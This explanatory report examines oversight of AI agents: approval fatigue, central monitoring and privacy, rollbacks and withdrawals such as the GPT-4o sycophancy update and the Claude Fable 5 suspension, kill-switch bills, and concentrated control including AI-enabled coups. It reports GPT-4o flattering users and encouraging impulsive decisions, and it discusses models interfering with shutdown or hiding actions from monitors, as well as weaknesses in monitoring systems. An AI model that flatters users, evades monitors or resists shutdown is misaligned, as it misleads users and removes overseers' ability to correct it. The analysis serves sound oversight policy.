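Giving a reviewer five minutes per alarm helps little if the reviewer has stopped paying attention. In Claude Code, a person must by default approve each action before the agent takes it, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of these requests. A careful person would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. The approval rate doesn't show whether users refuse the dangerous requests, which is what matters.

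Many users eventually stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. In 32% of cases people wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

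People also seem to be less involved where the work is harder to check. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, against 67% for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The longest stretches of unattended work are also growing, with the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn length rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. An agent that acts every 10 seconds would take 270 actions in 45 minutes.

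The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day that a human researcher worked. At that rate, even a researcher who did nothing but watch would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. A growing share of researchers were also running four or more sessions at once. The agents still needed help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October they completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

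Anthropic concludes that rules should not require a human to approve every action, and that what matters is whether people can monitor and intervene. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data support it, at least for software, where people can test the result. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most of those requests with an automatic check, though he notes that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. The sensible course for the invoice firm is to let the agents handle routine payments and save the clerks' attention for new suppliers, changed bank details and possible duplicates.

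### Privacy

Monitoring from the centre means that the developer collects records of other people's business. A year of a firm's invoices would reveal what it pays for materials, where its suppliers bank and which months it runs short of cash. A developer that kept such logs for thousands of firms would know a lot about markets it might enter, and thieves would have good reason to break in. The logs would also contain the bank details of suppliers who never agreed to the monitoring.

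One way to protect customers' privacy is to let people see only aggregates. Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the tool calls they studied. Claude classified the calls, and the researchers saw groups of similar actions with average scores for each group. The system also dropped any group with too few calls or customers, so that nobody could identify a single firm. This works well for studying trends, but it hides the rare cases that an overseer most needs to find. If ten runs in a million were harmful, each in a different way, they would never form a group large enough to appear.

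Deleting logs quickly limits what a thief can take or a curious employee can read, but it also limits what anyone can investigate. If the firm kept its logs for only two days, the record of Monday's payment would be gone by the time the second invoice arrived on Thursday. If a developer kept only the flagged runs, it would lose the evidence of everything its monitor had missed. Keeping a small random sample for longer, under tighter access rules, would preserve some of that evidence with a modest loss of privacy.

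Outside auditors can check a monitoring system without publishing what it records. In the METR and Redwood exercise, the two researchers could see internal code and documents only on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and staff accompanied them on site. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive material from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They found several vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has patched in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. This arrangement protects confidential information well, but outsiders have to trust both the auditor and the company's choice of what to withhold.

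Better monitoring can protect privacy by reducing the number of harmless runs that people read. With the single check in the earlier example, people open about 1,000 harmless runs a day, each of which may contain a customer's confidential papers. With the looser first check and the stricter second one, they open about 20. Software still processes the rest, and some customers will object even to that.

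Some faults can be found without a central log. The invoice firm can search for duplicate payments in its own records, which already contain the delivery notes and the bank transfers. To catch the fraudster who writes to 300 firms, someone has to compare information across customers, but they might need only coded versions of the bank account numbers, not the invoices.

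## Correcting and withdrawing a deployed system

The invoice firm's clerks discover that the reading agents have been copying some suppliers' bank details wrongly. The firm could send every invoice with new bank details to a clerk, rewrite the agents' instructions, move the reading to another model or turn the whole system off. Any of these might stop the wrong payments, but they differ in how long they take, how many correct payments they delay and how easy they are to reverse. A developer that finds a fault in its model has a similar choice, and its decision affects many more people.

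### From blocking one user to shutting down a model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a developer's options into five classes. It addresses models that customers reach through an interface, since a developer can't enforce these measures on downloaded weights. The last column shows what the invoice firm might notice if the developer applied each measure to the model behind the firm's agents.

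| Response | What the developer does | Effect on the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks an account or a group, or admits only approved customers | None, or a complete loss of service |
| Limits on frequency | Caps the number of requests an hour | Invoices wait once the firm reaches the cap |
| Limits on features | Filters outputs, or shortens the text the model can handle at once | Some long invoices fail |
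| Limits on uses | Forbids high-stakes applications, or stops the model from using tools | Agents can read invoices but not pay them |
| Shutdown | Takes the model off the market, cuts the power or destroys the model | Everything stops |

The classes are only roughly ordered from mild to severe. A limit on users is as bad as a shutdown for a customer it blocks. A request cap that no human user would notice can seriously disrupt a firm whose agents work around the clock. The invoice firm makes at least 500 requests an hour, so a cap of 300 would let it handle at most 60 of the 100 invoices that arrive each hour, leaving at least 960 waiting after 24 hours.

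One advantage of a cap over blocking users is that the developer doesn't need to know who is responsible. O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented company that raises its hourly limit on prompts. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour can now run without a break, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in fields such as energy and the emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and adding narrower restrictions before it lifts the cap. The cap also restricts innocent customers during those months, but the company can impose it on the first day.

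Some of these measures have to work automatically. A filter against instructions for making a pathogen has to block the text before the user sees it, which leaves no time for a human decision. But automatic rules catch only what somebody foresaw, so O'Brien and colleagues also want staff to be able to trigger a restriction by hand. They recommend that developers say in customers' contracts that such restrictions are possible, and agree in advance on a substitute for customers who can't safely lose the service.

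### Changing the system while it runs

Those classes describe what users lose. An engineer also has to choose a technical method for the correction, which largely determines how soon it arrives and whom it reaches. The times below are rough estimates.

| Means | Time needed | Reach | Reversal and side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions, placed before each conversation | Minutes to hours | Every conversation that begins with them | Easy to delete, but the model may not follow them |
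| A filter on requests or outputs | Minutes to adjust, days or weeks to build | Everything that passes the filter | Easy to switch off, but it also blocks harmless requests |
| Routing to another model | Minutes, if the other model is already running | Only the selected requests | Easy to end, but the other model may be weaker |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Hours to a day, if the old version still exists | Everyone using the new version | Reversible, but old faults return and improvements disappear |
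| Retraining | Weeks or longer | Everyone who receives the new version | Reversible if the developer keeps the old weights, but other behaviour may change too |

The quickest corrections leave the fault in the model. If the invoice firm tells its reading agents to copy bank details twice and compare the results, the model remains as prone to misreading as before, and a new kind of invoice may bring the errors back. Even retraining may not remove a fault entirely. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing its capability to produce them. It is therefore usually sensible to limit the damage with a quick fix first and repair the model afterwards.

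OpenAI did roughly this in April 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively agreeable. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of feedback, the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

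A company that runs its own model can therefore correct it for a vast number of people in a day without any of them installing anything. But the faulty version had been fully in use for about four days, and OpenAI spent more than half of that time detecting the problem and deciding how to respond. A faster rollback would have saved at most one day. The rollback also required a previous version that was ready to run and that OpenAI trusted more than the new one. A developer whose older model has a serious security flaw can't recover from a bad update as easily.

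The invoice firm can rewrite its agents' instructions, add a filter at its gateway or route requests to another model without asking anyone. It can't retrain a model it doesn't hold, and it can return to an earlier version only while its host still offers that version.

### Corrections that users cannot see

OpenAI announced its rollback, but Anthropic chose a less visible kind of correction when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the system card, the developer's account of a model's tests and limits, safeguards would detect requests aimed at developing the most advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) records a huge outcry. By 11 June Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It promised to send such requests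 visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and to give customers who use the developer interface a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic had a serious argument for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could release it sooner and expect very few false alarms.

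A filter with fewer false alarms can still do more harm if it is hidden, because people who don't know about a limit can't work around it. For example, a hidden filter might wrongly limit 100 legitimate requests while a visible one wrongly diverts 1,000. If researchers lose two hours on a poor answer each time the hidden filter makes an error, they lose 200 hours in total. If they lose five minutes to each visible error, because they see the notice and switch to another model, they lose about 83 hours.

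Hidden limits also mislead downstream overseers. If a developer secretly weakened the model that reads the firm's invoices, the firm's engineers would see more errors, look for the cause in their own harness, and might spend a week replacing working software.

There is still a case for some secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues mention that security staff sometimes hold back an automatic response so that an attacker doesn't realise they have noticed him. This gives staff time to identify him and work out how to keep him out. Such secrecy is legitimate if it targets an account that staff have specific grounds to suspect, ends after a fixed period and is open to review by someone outside the team that ordered it. Anthropic's limit covered a whole subject and everyone who asked about it, most of whom had presumably done nothing wrong.

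Keeping a filter's workings secret is easier to defend than concealing that it has altered an answer. A bank can refuse to explain its fraud rules and still tell a customer that it has blocked a payment. Anthropic had disclosed its policy in the system card, but a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the policy was the cause. Telling users when the limit applied would still leave open whether it was justified, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether.

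### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A day after that apology, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for all users. It had released the model together with Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

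Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

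The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models kept running. Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a short request about once a minute. He lost access at 9:59 p.m., and the error message recommended Opus 4.8 instead. That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, enough time for an agent that acts every ten seconds to take nearly 1,700 actions.

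Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It argued that a narrow weakness in the safeguards was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments if a statute set out a fair and transparent process. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report had described. If so, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could use another model. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product and had a strong commercial interest in the result.

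On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, about 18 days after the cut-off, and was due to return to the cloud hosts later. Its new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's figures, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

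The withdrawal was so broad because the order applied to people of certain nationalities, and Anthropic could switch off a model or an account but couldn't identify which accounts belonged to foreign nationals. Suppose 600 of a service's 1,000 users were foreign and the developer couldn't tell which. Leaving everyone connected would break the law, so the developer would have to cut off all 1,000, including 400 people the order didn't cover.

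One response is to collect more information. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. For a public service, this would mean checking the identity papers of a huge number of people and keeping records that put their privacy at risk, and the next order might concern an industry or a place of residence instead. Checking nationality would also have done little about the danger in June, since an American could have used the reported technique as easily as anyone else. The new filter suited that danger better because it acts on the type of request, but nobody had built it by 12 June.

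Keeping a list of approved customers is an easier way to prepare. Mythos 5 had few users, whom Anthropic already knew, which probably made it easier to restore access in part. O'Brien and colleagues recommend such lists because they let a developer cut off the public while keeping users such as hospitals connected. They also illustrate the risk with another invented case, in which a company whose filters no longer work considers keeping its approved customers connected but decides against it because attackers might break into those customers' accounts.

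### Stopping, containing and undoing

Switching off Fable 5 prevented new answers but did not affect the code and advice people had already received from it. Stopping an agent means preventing further actions. Containing it means keeping its past actions from causing further harm, and undoing those actions means reversing their effects.

The invoice firm's case shows the difference. Its system paid another 300 invoices on Sunday morning before the engineer answered the phone. Suppose 30 of these payments, worth €15,000, were duplicates. At five o'clock the engineer revokes the paying agents' credentials, which stops the agents but leaves all 300 existing instructions valid.

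The bank has not yet executed the last 100 payments. If it agrees to hold them, it will stop ten duplicates worth €5,000 but delay 90 correct payments. To contain the fault fully, the firm must also mark the affected records so that no clerk or other agent relies on them, and look for any program the agents started that is still running. These steps don't have to wait until the agents have stopped, so the controller could have asked the bank at two o'clock to hold outgoing payments, if the bank had someone on duty.

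The other 200 payments have gone out, including 20 duplicates worth €10,000. The firm can stop its agents by itself, but it can undo a payment only if the recipient cooperates. It has to ask its suppliers to return the duplicate payments or deduct them from their next invoices. If 18 of the 20 agree, the firm loses about €1,000. It would do far worse if the agents had paid a fraudster, who has no reason to agree.

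Postponing an effect is therefore often easier than reversing it. If the bank had held every payment for four hours, the firm could have cancelled all 300 at five o'clock, and its suppliers would hardly have noticed the wait. A holding period helps only if someone detects the fault before the period ends. It would not have prevented the payment of the packaging supplier's second invoice, because nothing about that payment looked wrong on the day.

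Undoing an agent's actions also depends on records. If an engineer deletes a faulty agent together with its logs, the firm may be unable to tell which 30 payments to reclaim. O'Brien and colleagues, whose procedure draws on a guide to computer security incidents from the US standards institute NIST, want responders to find the root cause and review the incident afterwards. They count destroying a model and its data as a form of shutdown. Responders should leave that until last, because it removes both the evidence and the chance of bringing the system back.

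### What a withdrawal costs

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced abusive messages, and in 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it produced false information. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that have become part of their customers' daily operations.

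The decision can be put as a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that a suspected fault is real, *H* the harm it would do if the system kept running while people investigated, and *C* the cost of interrupting the system for the same period. Withdrawal is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *H* gives the smallest chance that justifies a withdrawal, *C* ÷ *H*. So the greater the loss from an interruption, the more evidence an overseer needs before acting.

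Suppose two versions of the invoice firm each face a 5% chance that their agents are sending money to the wrong accounts. If the agents are doing so, the firm will lose €500,000 of the day's €1.2 million before anyone can confirm it. The lightly dependent version has kept its old invoice software, which can handle 80% of invoices. Processing the other 480 by hand, at six minutes each, would take clerks 48 hours of work and cost €1,440 at €30 an hour. The heavily dependent version has no other software and no spare clerks. Some of its suppliers refuse to deliver until they are paid, so a day's interruption would cost it €60,000 in lost production.

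| | Lightly dependent | Heavily dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm of continuing for a day (5% of €500,000) | €25,000 | €25,000 |
| Cost of a day's interruption | €1,440 | €60,000 |
| Better choice | Withdraw | Keep running |
| Smallest chance of a fault that justifies withdrawal | About 0.3% | 12% |

The same warning should lead one firm to switch off its system and the other to keep it running. The heavily dependent firm isn't reckless to carry on that day, because switching off would cost it more on average. Its mistake came earlier, when it gave up every alternative and left itself unable to respond to any warning weaker than 12%.

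Finer control can partly solve this problem. If the firm can stop only the payments while its agents keep reading and matching invoices, it can pay its most impatient suppliers by hand and delay the rest. Suppose this costs €4,000 a day. A 0.8% chance of a fault then justifies the pause, so the firm no longer has to keep a suspect system running.

A developer has to add up these costs across all its customers. If 990 customers are like the lightly dependent firm and ten are like the heavily dependent one, a day's shutdown would cost them about €2 million in total. Exempting the ten would save nearly a third of that, but it would leave the faulty model running at firms that have no other way to work, and an error may do the most damage at some of them.

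Anyone applying the rule will get the wrong answer if they leave out other people's losses. A developer that withdraws a model loses revenue and perhaps customers, while much of the harm from a faulty model falls on strangers. O'Brien and colleagues add that a cautious company may fall behind rivals who keep selling their models, and they suggest offsetting this with regulation, industry standards or financial incentives. They also caution against relying too much on substitutes. In some work, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, it may be safer to limit the model's role from the start than to plan for its removal.

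### Legal duties to stop or withdraw

The European Union has written such a duty into law, but it doesn't apply yet. Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, without waiting for an official order. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

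A law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duty. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and border control, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by safety law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers the bulk of the obligations in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. That chapter contains Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to halt a system safely. Until those dates, the Act's duties to build a stop button and to act on a known fault are mainly a guide to good practice.

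The US Congress is still debating the question. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require certain companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from generating output, cut off particular users and shut the system down. It would apply only to companies that offer others a system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing, and that earn at least $500 million a year from it.

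After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company would have to comply, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and notify users as far as is practical. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. When writing the permanent rules, the department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving dependent customers to an earlier version.

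Lieu cites the Fable 5 suspension as proof that the government needs the bill, because officials had to improvise with a trade law that offered "no graduated options". He is right about the lack of options, but his bill would probably not have applied in June. An emergency order under the bill requires an incident such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A report that people could get past a model's safeguards doesn't obviously fit any of these. The bill would also leave the export-control power in place, so the government could issue the same kind of order again.

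The bill may also not cover the incident that gave it momentum. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes events during structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties, whereas the Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The penalties could be too small to deter the largest companies. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. A company that earns $500 million a year from a system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it would have a strong reason to obey. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in more each day than the maximum fine, although the government could also take the company to court.

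By late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it lapses and its sponsors must introduce it again. In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy tried on 16 September to quickly pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced models but let the companies decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for prescribing drugs. Under Lieu's thresholds, the maker of such software wouldn't have to build one, but patients would still face an interruption if the software ran on a large model that the government had ordered a developer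 to shut down.

According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), another proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could apply to models before anyone deploys them. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop ways for organisations to discover, track and control agents, and comes closest of these bills to addressing the invoice firm's difficulties. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of the Frontier Act's two main sponsors is rewriting it and may go ahead without the other. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found in early December that lawmakers had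 not agreed on the core ideas for a final law.

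## Should control be concentrated in one place?

A government can order a developer to shut down a model only if the developer is able to. The more copies one party can stop, the more useful such an order is, and the more damage a mistaken or malicious one does. The argument for putting control in one place has four premises:

1. The harm from a faulty model grows until every copy has stopped.
2. One control point can stop every copy sooner than many separate ones can.
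3. Whoever holds that control point will know when to use it and be willing to.
4. The holder won't misuse it or lose it to somebody else.

### Reaching every copy

Suppose 1,000 firms process invoices with the same model, and a new version causes one wrong payment an hour at each firm. If the firms have to stop their own agents, perhaps 900 do so after an hour and the other 100 only after a day, when someone reads a report. Together they make 3,300 wrong payments, 2,400 of them at the slow firms. If the developer withdrew the model from everyone after two hours, the total would be 2,000. If it took four hours, the total would be 4,000, which is more than if the firms had stopped their own agents.

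The first premise, that harm grows with the number of copies running, holds mainly for continuing faults in something the copies share, such as the weights. If the fault lies in one firm's payment records, the other 999 systems are working properly and stopping them only delays invoices. Stopping a system also doesn't undo the harm already done. But when the first wrong payments appear, nobody may know where the fault is. That can justify briefly pausing all the systems, provided the customers can bear it.

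A harder objection to the second premise is that a developer can stop only the copies that depend on it, and people who want what a withdrawn model could do may find it in a model whose weights anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

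The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That is still short enough to matter. Later that month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

These estimates may make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis that compares public tests with private ones, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's index, the four months would become nearly eight. But according to the same analysis, some companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look too large.

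The objection that people can switch to other models applies more to misuse than to malfunction. An attacker who loses one model can use another, so withdrawing a model gives defenders at most a few months to repair vulnerable software. But if a model misreads bank details, withdrawing it stops those errors, even if people can still download other models.

Frequent use of a central stop may also reduce its reach, because a central order cannot stop customers who have switched to downloaded models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that restrictions like the Fable 5 order could push other countries towards open-weight models. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

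### Knowing when to stop, and being willing to

A developer often can't tell that something is wrong, as with the packaging supplier's second invoice. Even when it can, stopping costs it money.

Suppose a suspected fault in a model would cause €100 million of harm if it were real, and pausing the model would cost the customers €3 million and the developer €2 million. For everyone together, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 5%. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through compensation and lost business, a real fault would cost it €10 million, so pausing saves it money only if the chance is above 20%. Between 5% and 20%, the developer has a financial reason to keep the model running at other people's expense.

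Companies have sometimes accepted such setbacks. OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei would extend the delay if he was dissatisfied with progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time.

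These decisions are evidence of willingness, but they mostly affected work inside the companies. Withdrawing a product that customers pay for every day would be a harder test. Neither company seems to expect goodwill to be enough, and both want rules that bind their competitors. OpenAI called for common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind faster ones, and Amodei argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

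Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, rejects self-governance in principle. He argues that a company that judges its own model isn't governing it, just as a football team that referees its own match isn't refereeing. He proposes a separate "judgment layer" that is connected to the system while it runs but structurally outside it, and whose decisions outsiders can inspect.

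The comparison proves less than he claims, because a faulty model is still switched off when the company that owns it does the switching. His test is also too strict. An arrangement passes only if it addresses the full range of threats, so one that prevented nineteen harms in twenty would fail along with one that prevented none.

The separation is still a good idea. A developer could keep the switch while someone with no stake in its revenue decided when to use it. That person might then stop the model on the slightest suspicion, because they would take the blame for the €100 million of harm but pay none of the €5 million for a pause.

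### Misuse, theft and orders from a state

A central control point is more dangerous if its holder can change the system as well as stop it. At the invoice firm, someone who can only stop payments can delay €1.2 million a day, while someone who can secretly rewrite the agents' instructions can send part of that money to himself. A developer that can retrain a model can change the system for all its customers at once.

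Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing a government by force has so far needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. If AI systems did their work and obeyed only a few people, perhaps secretly, that obstacle would disappear. Armies and ministries would first have to depend on AI far more than they do now. But people would need to decide who may alter such systems, and who checks the alterations, before that happens, because afterwards those few people might be able to block any change.

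An attacker who breaks into the control point could shut down service for every customer or prevent the overseer from shutting anything down. If the system fails closed, as OpenAI's Control Room does, an attacker will find it harder to keep the models running against the overseer's wishes but easier to cause a general outage, because disabling the control service stops the models. Protecting such a system takes a great deal of work. UA.News reports that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal. The number of vulnerabilities that remain can't be inferred from this figure.

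A state can order a company to use its control over a system, so it doesn't need to break in. The Fable 5 order cut off customers around the world within hours, and RUSI writes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". RUSI worries more that developers have no shared standards for who gets access to their models, so each has to negotiate with Washington alone. A company that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk, as it did Anthropic, has little leverage to refuse.

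Governments may still need the power to stop a model, since a developer with a lot of revenue at stake may not yield to anyone else, but the form of that power matters. RUSI's analysis contrasts the EU AI Act, which gives officials published legal powers to examine models, with a US executive order under which a classified threshold determines which models the government sees before release. A company can challenge a published rule in public, and outsiders can tell when an official has gone beyond it.

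### OpenAI and Cursor

Commercial interests can also influence how a developer uses its control. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor to get a coding agent that could compete with products such as OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI was therefore about to supply a competitor with models.

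On 28 August OpenAI announced that it planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would not provide future ones. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cites a contract that Twitter broke after Musk bought the company, and his admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. IDC, a market research firm, judged in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument".

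OpenAI never carried out its plan to cut off access. When the deadline came, it extended access without setting a new deadline. On 2 December it announced an agreement with SpaceX to keep its models in the product, now called Grok Build, and to add more capable ones. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind and that almost nothing is known about those protections.

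OpenAI may have meant what it wrote in August, and a developer should be able to cut off a customer that breaks its terms. The new protections may have resolved its concern. But a company that wanted to weaken a competitor could have made the same announcement, then dropped the plan when it was offered a better deal. Outsiders can't rule out either explanation while the terms stay secret.

The threat alone was a burden on programmers, who had eleven weeks to prepare for a loss that never came. It would have been worse without the contract, which let OpenAI cancel only within a limited time after the change of ownership. OpenAI also gave the longest notice the contract provided for. According to IDC, programmers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts.

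A firm that depends on one model could ask for a contract that lets the developer suspend service immediately for a danger it names, but requires months of notice before it suspends service in a dispute over terms or ownership.

### When many services share one model

Concentrating control can do harm even when whoever holds it is honest and competent. Suppose each model is out of service on 1% of days. If 1,000 firms use the same model, they all stop together on three or four days a year. If they are split equally among ten models that fail independently, each firm still loses three or four days a year, but an outage usually stops only 100 firms at once.

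Simultaneous failures matter because firms draw on the same reserves. Suppose the available temporary clerks and spare software can handle the invoices of 200 firms. If all the firms use a single model, 800 of them have no help each day it fails. If they are spread across ten models, the reserves run out only when at least three models fail on the same day, which happens about once in 24 years.

Using ten models also has drawbacks. Each of the ten developers has to find and repair the faults in its own model, and some will be worse at it than others. If all ten models run on one host's computers, or if one faulty program sits between them and the customers, the models may still fail together. A firm can also create a single point of failure by sending every task through one orchestrator.

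A firm can get much of the benefit of using several models by using one and keeping another ready. It has to test the backup regularly on real invoices, or it may discover during an outage that its harness no longer works with that model. It should also ask which backup other firms have chosen, because if 1,000 firms switch to the same model on the same morning, the host may not have enough computers to serve them.

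### Local switches beneath a central one

The objections to concentrating control are stronger against giving one party every power than against having a central stop. In the example of 1,000 firms and a faulty model, local stops alone led to 3,300 wrong payments, and a central stop alone, after two hours, led to 2,000. If the firms can stop their own agents and the developer also withdraws the model after two hours, 900 firms stop after one hour and the other 100 after two, which reduces the total to 1,100.

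Under this arrangement, a copy runs only while both the developer and the firm allow it. Either can stop it without the other's consent, and the other cannot overrule that decision. The firm catches faults that only it can recognise, and the developer steps in when customers are asleep or inattentive.

The founder of the web-publishing software Drupal proposes a similar division of legal duties in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es). Model developers would be responsible for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of the files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He argues that governments should block a model's release only if the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger.

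Assigning each duty to the party that can perform it is sensible, and also works for models with published weights, which no one can recall. The risk is that each party relies on the others. A firm may ignore an odd payment because it assumes the developer is monitoring the model, while the developer assumes its customers check their payments. A duty to report faults as well as prevent them would help.

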